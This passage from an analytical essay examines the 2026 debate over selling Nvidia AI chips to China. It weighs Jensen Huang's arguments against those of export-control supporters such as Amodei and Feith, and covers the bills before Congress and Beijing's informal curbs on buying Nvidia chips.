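Patel doubted that software ties AI developers to one kind of chip as firmly as Huang believes. He pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. If a lab can move between three kinds of accelerator, he argued, Nvidia's engineers can surely adapt a Chinese open model originally written for Ascend. Huang replied that such moves take a lot of work, and that buyers in poorer countries will choose whatever runs well out of the box.

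That reply is partly persuasive, since a small company cannot do what Anthropic does. But Nvidia could do the work once for a popular model and give the result to everyone, and it has a strong commercial reason to do so. When Patel made this point, Huang said only, "We're going to do our best."

Patel also asked why Nvidia's presence would hold back China's own industry, since Chinese companies had learned to make good electric cars and phones even with Tesla and Apple selling theirs there. Huang answered that programmers cannot switch chips as easily as drivers can switch car brands. He cited x86 and Arm, the two designs behind most ordinary processors, which have stayed dominant for decades because replacing them takes so much time and effort. His argument is reasonable for customers who are free to choose, but a government that wants a domestic alternative can order companies to switch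 anyway.

Huang claims both that Nvidia would beat Huawei if it could compete and that China will manage without Nvidia. The exchange about these two claims troubled Patel most. Huang thought it was obvious how they fit together, since people prefer the better product but buy the worse one if they must. That is consistent as a description of the market, but it doesn't explain how much worse off Chinese AI companies are with the second choice. When Patel said that better chips meant more compute for China, Huang did not deny it. "And of course we're going to send them compute," he said. "So what?" He thinks the added compute is worth accepting to keep Chinese developers on American technology.

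### What the argument predicts

Huang told Patel that in a few years the United States will want to sell its AI technology to India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and will find that it gave up the second-largest market in the world "for no good reason at all". He gave no specific date or measure for this forecast, so it is harder to test than the steps of his argument.

If sales blocked by the export controls go to Chinese suppliers, those suppliers should sell more when Washington tightens the rules. Chinese companies should also want to buy from Nvidia again when Washington loosens the rules, even if Beijing stops them. Most importantly, China's total supply of compute should not end up far below what it would have been without the controls. A large and lasting shortage would mean that Huawei had replaced only part of the lost supply.

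The claim that these sales pay for better chips depends on Huawei being able to make more chips when customers want more, which Huang tends to take for granted. If a shortage of factory capacity or high-bandwidth memory already limits Huawei's output, and it would sell every chip it made with or without Nvidia in the market, then Nvidia's absence might bring it higher prices and more certain orders. That would give it more money to invest, but few extra chips for some years. Huang's case therefore depends heavily on whether supply is as plentiful as he says. He told Patel that China has plenty of processors and plenty of HBM2, an older generation of the memory. Asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said, "A ton. Millions."

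If Huang is right, leading Chinese models should begin to appear first on Ascend, or run noticeably better on it, and Chinese developers should spend less time on CUDA. It would count against his position if most of these developers kept training on Nvidia's chips, including chips rented abroad, and adapted the finished models to Ascend afterwards.

The last step would take the longest. Huawei would have to sell many Ascend systems abroad to customers who could have bought from Nvidia, partly because of Chinese models. A few sales to buyers the United States also refuses to supply would be little evidence that Huawei can compete. Patel thought this step the least likely, because Huawei's export chips would have to compete with Nvidia products made on far more advanced production lines. Huang answered that the gains between Nvidia's recent chip generations had come mostly from design and software.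 By his figures, the transistors improved by about 75% between Hopper and Blackwell, while whole-system performance rose fiftyfold.

### Support from outside Nvidia

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and does not share Nvidia's commercial interest, reaches a similar conclusion. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, written after Huang's reinstatement in November 2026, he argues that Chinese companies had been willing customers for American chips. He says that cutting them off helps the Communist Party, which wants a self-sufficient industry that those companies might otherwise have resisted paying for. He notes that Beijing launched a $47 billion semiconductor investment fund, Big Fund III, in May 2024 and now discourages purchases from Nvidia.

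That evidence supports only part of his case. It shows that Beijing wants its own chips badly enough to spend heavily on them, but Beijing might have done so without American controls. Mueller makes the more useful point that Chinese internet companies had good reason to avoid inferior domestic chips when they could get the best ones from Nvidia, and the controls removed much of that reason.

Mueller goes further than Huang in rejecting the thinking behind the controls. Huang says America must win the AI race, while Mueller denies that there is a race, since AI has no finish line. He describes AI as a mostly civilian information technology and compares the chip rules to American attempts in the 1990s to control cryptography as a weapon. The US government relented after protests from business and civil society, and in his view the internet then became safer and American companies came to lead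 the market.

The comparison with encryption controls is weaker than it looks. Anyone could copy encryption software at almost no cost, so the controls could hardly keep it from foreigners. Advanced chips are physical goods that very few factories can make. A government may also fail to control chips, but for different reasons.

Thompson, the Stratechery analyst, told Huang in 2025 that he agreed with him but would not drop the controls altogether. He thought it was backwards for the United States to restrict chips while letting China buy the machines that make them, because machines are much easier to track. He overstated the contrast, since the United States already restricted some of that equipment. But his policy addresses the main weakness in Huang's, which is that China could use the years of access to Nvidia's chips to build up a replacement. Under Thompson's policy, Nvidia would compete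 for Huawei's customers while a lack of machinery limited Huawei's production and made a replacement harder to build. Huang let the suggestion pass without endorsing it.

The Trump administration has also accepted a version of the argument. Howard Lutnick's wish to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology matches Huang's point about software. Lutnick's support is weaker as independent confirmation because Huang had lobbied the administration and the government was to receive a share of the sales.

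### Huang's financial interest

Nvidia would gain enormously if Washington and Beijing both took Huang's advice. By his own estimate of the market, even a tenth of China's business would be worth $5 billion a year. When Huang met Republican senators in private in December 2025, a critic did not blame him for his motives but said that, for "objective advice" on selling technology to China, "he's not it", according to Brown's Associated Press story, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, called him an unreliable narrator who was "talking his agenda and book", an expression for investors who recommend what they already own.

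His lobbying shows how the interest works in practice. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has accused him of trying to kill the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. In the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*, she also complained that he had dinner with her Republican colleagues after declining to testify in public. Someone concerned only with American leadership might have supported the bill, since Huang himself says that Americans should get the best chips first. His opposition does not prove bad faith, because he may have thought the rule clumsy or unnecessary.

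Like Nvidia, makers of AI models have an interest in the controls, because they benefit if their Chinese rivals have less compute. Huang told Patel that the United States was conceding China "all for the benefit of one company", and Mueller accuses a few large American firms of wanting protection from foreign competitors. But a company's interest is a poor reason to dismiss the case for or against the controls.

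### The affair, the resignation and the reinstatement

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips, of diverting some of them to China.

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, 11 days after he left. Less than a week earlier, its chair, Harvey Jones, had said Huang's conduct conflicted with the company's code, so it would not rehire him. President Trump then pressed for his return. According to China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026), Nvidia said input from the US government had given the directors confidence that his return posed "no national security risk". Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% that day. Members of both parties objected, and Republican Senator Pete Ricketts said Nvidia still had to answer for "unaccounted-for chips".

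American officials have given inconsistent accounts of Alice Huang. The New York Times first reported that they had concluded she was an intelligence asset. On 24 November, it reported that intelligence officials had told congressional aides they still did not fully understand her role. Political Wire's *Officials Brief Congressional Staff on Nvidia Affair* (2026) reproduces that passage. Kanchwala's *Love, Not Spying* relays reports that officials had no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed her to spy on Jensen Huang, but that she stayed in contact with Chinese intelligence during the affair.

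By December the FBI had assessed that American intelligence did not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. Both statements appear in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Huang rejects spy allegations in U.S. congressional hearing* (2026). Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, has an obvious reason to stress them, but it attributes them to named American agencies.

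Huang answered questions from House members under oath for more than 11 hours on 1 December. He appeared before the Senate two days later. He said he had not believed Alice Huang was a spy and that the US government had never warned him about her. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate, he denied ever giving her confidential information. He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought would divert them to China.

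The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) lists things Huang said he did not know or recall, including how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and why it had stopped. The Republican chairmen who questioned him accused him of "willful blindness" in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Their accusation is a political judgement, and there is no public finding that Huang broke export law.

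Some critics have drawn conclusions about Huang's views on China as well as his conduct. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in The Straits Times that everything he had pitched in recent years had "gone out the window", whether or not he was right. This was a sensible political prediction, because a senator who wanted to vote for looser controls in December 2026 would not have wanted Huang as the chief witness. Mueller complains that the scandal did have this effect, because people talking about spies assumed the controls were wise.

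Huang's argument could still be right. People don't have to trust him to look for evidence of whether Chinese developers are moving from CUDA to Ascend. Hendrix records that Warren, who has no sympathy for Huang's position, told the Senate hearing that the main questions were "not about who Mr. Huang slept with". Her complaint about Nvidia's profits does not depend on whether he knew Alice Huang.

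Huang's credibility matters more when he asks people to take his word for a fact, such as that Huawei has shipped millions of chips or that China has plenty of memory for them. He has a commercial reason to make Huawei sound strong and a record of playing down inconvenient facts. At CSIS in December 2025 he joked about reports that people were smuggling Nvidia's GPUs, saying that one of its data centre systems weighed two tons and that he "would love to see it". A year later he told the Senate, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

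## The opposing position: keep advanced chips from China

Huang thinks selling Nvidia's chips to China is worthwhile despite the compute China would gain. People who want to keep advanced chips from China think that compute matters most. They expect it to strongly influence which country leads in AI, and they doubt that China can produce enough of its own for some years. They argue that a chip sold today adds to China's compute immediately, while any harm the sale does to Huawei comes later.

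Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American AI lab that makes Claude, is the industry's best-known supporter of this position. In January 2026, days after the H200 rule came out, he said that shipping the chips would be "a big mistake" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison is overdone, since most H200s would do ordinary commercial work. In July he made the case more soberly in a statement on Anthropic's website, saying "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." His reason was scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute.

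David Feith made the case at greater length in June, in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). Feith, now at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, used to run technology policy at the White House's National Security Council. He granted that China has world-class engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but called compute the likely deciding factor and China's "principal chokepoint".

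### Why compute matters so much

A developer with more compute can train larger models, serve more customers and try out more ideas. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research rather than for training and running its public models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). A chip shortage therefore slows the search for better methods as well as the training of the next model. According to the same analysis, the advantage of having more compute compounds because better products bring in revenue that pays for more research.

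Chinese companies say much the same. Feith cites executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have described the shortage of advanced chips as their major constraint. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* shows that Chinese commentators also openly acknowledged the gap in the debate over the H200. Executives who want Beijing to let them import chips have a reason to complain, but little to gain from telling customers and investors that their models are short of compute.

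*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China would if China neither bought nor smuggled American chips. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that lead to between 6.7 and 1.2 times. The ranges are wide because nobody knew how many chips China would buy, or how much American companies would use a fast, low-precision arithmetic that the newer Blackwell chips can do and the H200 cannot.

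Huang put Chinese models only about six months behind the best American ones in December 2025, which is odd if compute matters this much. In his testimony, Feith gives three possible explanations: Chinese companies rent chips abroad, train their models on the answers of American ones (a practice called distillation), and use smuggled hardware. He cites an estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

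These explanations are plausible, but they are in tension with his claim that the controls have worked. If China got a third of its compute from smugglers, it was less short of compute than the Institute's no-smuggling estimate implies. Feith reads the smuggling as one of the "signs of a policy that is biting". It shows that Chinese buyers badly want the chips, but not how much the controls have slowed them.

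### Whether a sale adds compute or replaces Huawei's

Huang's argument depends on Nvidia's sales coming at Huawei's expense. The Institute for Progress says they mostly would not, because Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet Chinese demand and would sell what it makes anyway. Its analysts also expected Beijing to keep up demand for domestic chips through purchasing rules. On this view, American sales would mostly add to China's total supply of AI chips. Feith goes further and says that looser controls would "subsidize" China's drive for its own chips.

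Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar conclusion when Trump approved H200 sales to China. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, he calculated that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise make in any year before 2028 or 2029. He also noted that Huawei's published plans include no chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027.

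Huang worries about who will supply the world's AI in ten years, while Amodei thinks the next few years matter more. In a September essay quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Amodei argued that tighter restrictions could widen America's lead over "the next 3-5 years", when he expects AI to matter most geopolitically. Neither man can prove his timetable. If Amodei's is right, keeping compute out of China now matters more than a chip that Huawei might design in 2030 with the profits from a protected market. If AI spreads slowly, as electricity did, Huang's concern about suppliers and standards becomes much stronger.

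Amodei has also answered Huang's telecommunications comparison. According to Analytics India Magazine, he told an audience in January that spreading American technology abroad may make sense for network equipment, but that AI is far more powerful. "Imagine 100 million people smarter than any Nobel Prize winner," he said, all under one country's control. That is a reason to care more about near-term compute, but it doesn't show whether Huang is wrong about how Huawei would grow.

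Events in 2026 make the Institute's claim that sales would replace almost nothing look too strong. McGuire had called China's refusal of the weaker H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Washington then offered better chips, and Beijing held up most of those too. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Feith suggested in June that some officials might be holding out for Blackwells. But if Beijing blocked the H200 partly to help Huawei, as Bloomberg reported, it must have thought that imports would take some business from Huawei, now or later.

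### A batch of 100,000 H200s

If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s to a Chinese developer, the developer would have enough computing power to train a very large model. It would have a little over a third of the computing power of Colossus, the data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI. McGuire put Colossus at the equivalent of 275,000 H200s and called it the largest data centre then operating.

McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found Huawei's Ascend 910C to perform about 60% as well as an H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as an H200. To get the same computing power from Huawei, the developer would need:

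100,000 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 167,000 Ascends

At an assumed price of $25,000 each, those would cost about $4.2 billion. How much of that Huawei loses depends on how many Ascends the developer would have bought and received. The shares in this table are hypothetical.

| Share of the H200s that replace Ascends | Compute added, in H200s | Sales Huawei forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | $0 |
| A quarter | 75,000 | $1.0 billion |
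| Half | 50,000 | $2.1 billion |
| All | 0 | $4.2 billion |

In the second row, Huawei loses about $200 million of research money if it puts a fifth of its sales into research. That money would have improved chips several years away, while the developer gets the equivalent of 75,000 extra H200s working this year. Someone who shares Amodei's timetable would therefore readily choose to keep the chips from China.

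The table leaves out two effects that favour Huang. Even if Huawei still sold every chip, competition from Nvidia might force it to charge less. If Huawei makes a million AI chips in 2026, McGuire's middle estimate, a 5% price cut on all of them would cost it $1.25 billion, more than the lost sales in the second row. The table also doesn't count the engineers who would keep writing for CUDA instead of learning Huawei's tools, which Huang thinks matters most.

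Huang's case is weaker on compute if Nvidia sells a much larger batch. A million Ascends do the work of about 600,000 H200s, so if Nvidia sold three million H200s and Huawei lost all million of its sales, China would still gain the equivalent of about 2.4 million H200s. Sales on that scale could hurt Huawei badly, as Huang wants, but only by giving Chinese developers several times the compute that Huawei could have sold them.

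### Military use

Supporters of the controls also say that the United States cannot sell chips to Chinese companies without helping China's armed forces and intelligence services. The same accelerator can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks targets from satellite pictures, and an exporter cannot see which use it is put to. Feith points to precise strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 as a sign of what AI will add to warfare. Feith also points to surveillance that combines people's voices, faces, movements and purchases.

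Huang told CNN in July 2025 that Americans need not worry about this, because the Chinese military would not rely on technology that Washington could cut off at any time. His reply has some force for equipment that has to work during a war, such as a missile defence system, because it would be unwise to depend on the enemy for replacement chips.

This argument has much less force for research and training. A chip already in China keeps working without American permission, and engineers can train a model on Nvidia's chips and then run it on Huawei's. Military researchers also don't seem to be as cautious as Huang expects. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the People's Liberation Army bought servers made by Super Micro, an American company, that contained restricted Nvidia chips. The purchases don't prove that the chips were used for weapons work. Senator Warren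 said in June that the chips were already being used for military purposes, according to TNW's *Jensen Huang won't testify before the Senate on Nvidia's China chip sales*.

The military argument has a gap. A weapons laboratory may need only a few thousand chips, and it can probably get them from smugglers even if Alibaba is barred from buying a hundred thousand. Limits on commercial sales make more sense if the danger comes from the commercial models themselves. Feith gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful abilities in cyberattack and defence. If a Chinese company trained a similar model, the Chinese state could use it, and training it would take so many chips that smuggling them would be hard.

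### How far behind is far enough?

Most people in this debate would let China buy some chips but not others. Amodei opposes selling it any "powerful" ones. McGuire and the Institute for Progress opposed selling it the H200 specifically, and McGuire writes in the title of a paper that the controls "should remain". Others would allow some sales if America kept a safe lead, but they disagree about how to measure that lead.

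The Trump administration has compared exported chips with Nvidia's best, and it allows H200 sales to China because Blackwell is a generation ahead. Huang similarly says that America should have the best chips first and the most of them.

How far a chip trails Nvidia's best is an incomplete measure, because buyers can make up for older chips by spending more. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H200 gives about 70% as much training performance per dollar as the B300, Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip. A Chinese laboratory could therefore build a training supercomputer as powerful as an American one for about 50% more, and Beijing might pay part of the difference. In late 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips, the H200's generation. This argument weakens as Nvidia releases newer chips, but the Institute found that developers had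 typically used a generation for frontier training for about four years.

The Institute for Progress had made a similar point about the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia hoped to sell in China. The chip would have had half the B300's performance at half the price, according to the Institute's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), so a buyer could have made up the difference by buying twice as many. Tim Fist, a director of the Institute, said in *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* that selling meaningful quantities would be "functionally ending the export control regime". Trump refused to allow the B30A's sale to China.

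AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes tying the quality of exported chips to what China can make for itself, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute rather than the largest possible one. A strict version would rule out the H200 for now, since it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, according to the Institute for Progress. An advantage of this plan is that the limit would rise only when Huawei improved, whereas a limit set one generation behind Nvidia rises every time Nvidia improves. The plan would also let Nvidia compete with Huawei for the same customers, which is what Huang says he wants.

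Any such plan also needs to limit the number of chips. The Carnegie analysis argues that the key question is whether China gets a few hundred thousand H200-class chips or several million. Nvidia and AMD's licence applications alone covered 3.4 million chips. In McGuire's hypothetical, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance share three million equally. Each would get 750,000, enough for a single data centre nearly three times as powerful as Colossus.

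Feith would put more effort into restricting the machines that make chips. He thinks they may be the most important part of export control, because a machine lets China make chips for years, while a finished chip gives it compute today. That is close to what Thompson suggested to Huang, but Feith wants to restrict both the machines and the chips.

### Who gains from the controls

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, some of which give their models away, and it would gain if they had less compute. Critics less often mention that it may also gain as an American buyer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Institute for Progress warned that, when supply is tight, chips made for China use memory and factory capacity that could go into Blackwells for American buyers.

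Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the state-run Global Times that commercial interests motivated Amodei's September essay. He also found it contradictory to restrict China while admitting that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. This is a difficulty for Amodei, although countries often negotiate limits with rivals they are also trying to outdo.

Some evidence suggests that Amodei's position is not simply self-interested. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes that Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, so he is arguing against the business interests of one of his own backers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July he declined to support a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He acknowledged that stopping American businesses from using such models would protect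 companies like his from competition, but said "that has never been my goal". Someone who cared only about Anthropic's sales would probably have wanted the ban as well. Still, he supports the restriction that hurts his Chinese rivals most, so his claims about compute are worth checking against other people's figures, as are Huang's about Huawei.

### The bills in Congress

Senators of both parties now want tighter rules. At the 3 December hearing, Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", Mollman reports. Warren said she had never met an American of either party who wanted to "let the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us", according to Hendrix. Republicans are not fully united, however. A year earlier, Mike Rounds of South Dakota spoke sympathetically of Nvidia's wish to compete in China again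 some day, though he added that the company accepted the need for controls, Brown reported.

Congress is close to putting three bills into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes them as they stood on 4 December:

| Bill | What it would do |
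|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad |
| Chip Security Act | Oblige the Commerce Department to set rules for tracking exported advanced AI chips, either by location or through stock checks, so that diverted ones can be found |
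| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan; give allied governments 150 days to bring their own rules into line |

The AI Overwatch Act would still let the Commerce Department license H200 sales case by case, so it stops well short of what Amodei wants. It would ban Blackwell sales to China, but Trump already refuses to allow those, so the ban would mainly stop him from changing his mind, for instance as part of a deal with Xi. The bill's 30-day review could matter more to Nvidia's present business, because it would give Congress a chance to block sales the administration had approved.

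The MATCH Act became milder in negotiation. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the revised version would require them to get American permission.

In June, members of the Senate Banking Committee were calling for a committee vote on the chip bills (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). The following month Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). Tim Scott held out longest, first signalling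 his support for the chip measures on the day Huang testified (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, quoting Politico).

Nvidia fought the measures for much of the year. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften them, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). At the December hearing, Banks brought up Nvidia's earlier campaign against his GAIN AI Act. He said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he did not recall the comment.

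None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. Negotiators had not yet published the final defence bill, which both chambers still had to pass and the president still had to sign. In 2025 the White House had backed Nvidia's successful effort to remove the GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill.

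## Beijing's position: buy Chinese chips where possible

American rules determine which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Since the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities have also been deciding which of those chips Chinese companies may buy, and they have discouraged or held up purchases of most of them. They have published very little about this, and much of the reporting relies on anonymous sources, so the evidence for some of the measures is weaker than headlines imply. Unpublished instructions suit Beijing because officials can relax them for one company or one chip without repealing a rule.

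### The H20 and the alleged backdoor

Beijing began with a public move on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would license the H20 again. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced on its website that it had summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in the chip, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a device. The regulator said it aimed to protect Chinese users under the laws on network security, data security and personal information, according to *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), a Xinhua report reprinted by the state newspaper China Daily.

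Those laws let officials summon a company when they find a significant risk, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains. A summons carries no penalty in itself, and a company that refuses to fix a flaw faces a fine of at most 500,000 yuan, which is trivial for Nvidia. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed one in May 2023, about seven weeks after the regulator opened it. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and private companies became wary of them too.

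The regulator's statement relied on American sources and contained no technical finding about the H20. It cited a proposal by members of Congress to fit exported chips with tracking, and a claim it attributed to unnamed American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

The Chip Security Act, the proposal in Congress, is meant to find smuggled chips. One way to do that is to time how quickly a chip responds to a server in a known place, since the speed of the signal limits how far away the chip can be. That alone would not let anyone disable the chip. But a Chinese buyer would find it hard to confirm that the chip's hidden software did nothing else, and Beijing's suspicion will seem more justified if Washington makes tracking compulsory.

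State media went further than the regulator. On 10 August a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and told consumers they could choose not to buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025).

Officials were meanwhile giving companies similar advice in private. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials had sent notices to a range of firms in the weeks before 12 August discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was informal and was strongest for government and national security work. That fits a real fear of backdoors, because a compromised chip could do the most damage there. The same fear is a weaker reason to discourage commercial uses,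 such as an online retailer's product recommendations.

### From one chip to whole data centres

In September 2025 the regulator went beyond advice and instructed companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed this workstation chip, which can also run AI models, to stay within the American limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The regulator did not publish the instruction. The Financial Times learned of it from three people, and Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) also cites people familiar with the matter.

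The order was narrower than many people thought. The Financial Times first wrote that it covered "all" of Nvidia's AI chips, then removed the word, as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction. But the order came only days after Beijing found that Nvidia had violated China's antitrust law, according to *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025), so Chinese companies had good reason to be cautious about Nvidia's other products.

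Before issuing the order, regulators asked Chinese chipmakers about their products and concluded that they matched or beat the weakened chips Nvidia could sell in China, according to Maginative's *China just Banned its Tech Giants from Buying NVIDIA Chips*. The chipmakers stood to benefit from a favorable comparison. Huang, in London for Trump's state visit, said that Nvidia could be of service to a market only "if a country wants us to be".

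Two sources told Reuters in November 2025 that the government had issued guidance requiring new data centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, according to the Reuters story carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). The guidance was stricter than in August, when officials had reportedly asked data centre operators to get half of their chips from Chinese makers.

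The government did not announce this guidance either. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, says the government "reportedly" ordered it. The guidance could affect a lot of buying, since data centre projects in China have drawn $100 billion of state funding since 2021, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*, but it was unclear how many of them it would cover. As reported, the guidance did not bar Tencent or Alibaba from filling a privately funded data centre with Nvidia's chips.

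### Small quantities of the H200

When the United States offered China a much better chip, the H200, in December 2025, Beijing had already switched to encouraging Chinese chips, ABC News reported. Companies needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, for each H200 purchase. The commission approved almost none for months, including around the May summit.

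The first sign of an opening came in July 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited quantities of Nvidia's H200 chips for training. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted the companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of those kept off the mainland, and regulators were directing buyers to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that Hong Kong doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

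Two people told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese ministries involved did not answer Reuters' questions, so all of these terms come from press reports, though the reports agree well with one another.

They also fit Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper data centre products to China in the quarter to October, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. That was about 2% of its data centre revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, $2.4 billion would have bought 96,000 H200s. The stock in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion at the same price, so Nvidia had probably not yet counted most of it as sales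 to China.

On 16 November Washington announced tighter chip rules. The next day Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China.

Beijing was more open to a weaker chip, Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 workstation card. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others how many they wanted, and regulators signalled that they would approve the purchases. This account also comes from The Information, as relayed by The News International in *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). A year earlier, the internet regulator had told the same companies to cancel their orders for another Nvidia workstation chip. The most likely reason for the change is that Chinese chipmakers could not keep up with demand.

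### Why officials prefer Chinese chips

Chinese officials and commentators' most convincing worry is that supply could be cut off. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told the state-run Global Times that Washington "eases" its export controls "for a while, then revokes the licenses" (*US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress*, 2026). Recent events support him. A Chinese company that had planned around the H20 lost its supply in April 2025, and one that had planned around the H200 lost its supply in November 2026, although both chips had been legal to buy.

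Chinese officials also noticed what Americans said about the purpose of the sales. Geopolitechs reports that scepticism about the H20 rose sharply in China after Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described it as an outdated chip whose sale could slow Huawei's growth. China's Commerce Ministry denied that Beijing had asked for the chip. Huang argues in Washington that selling Nvidia's chips keeps Chinese developers on CUDA. That argument also gives Chinese planners a good reason to reject the chips.

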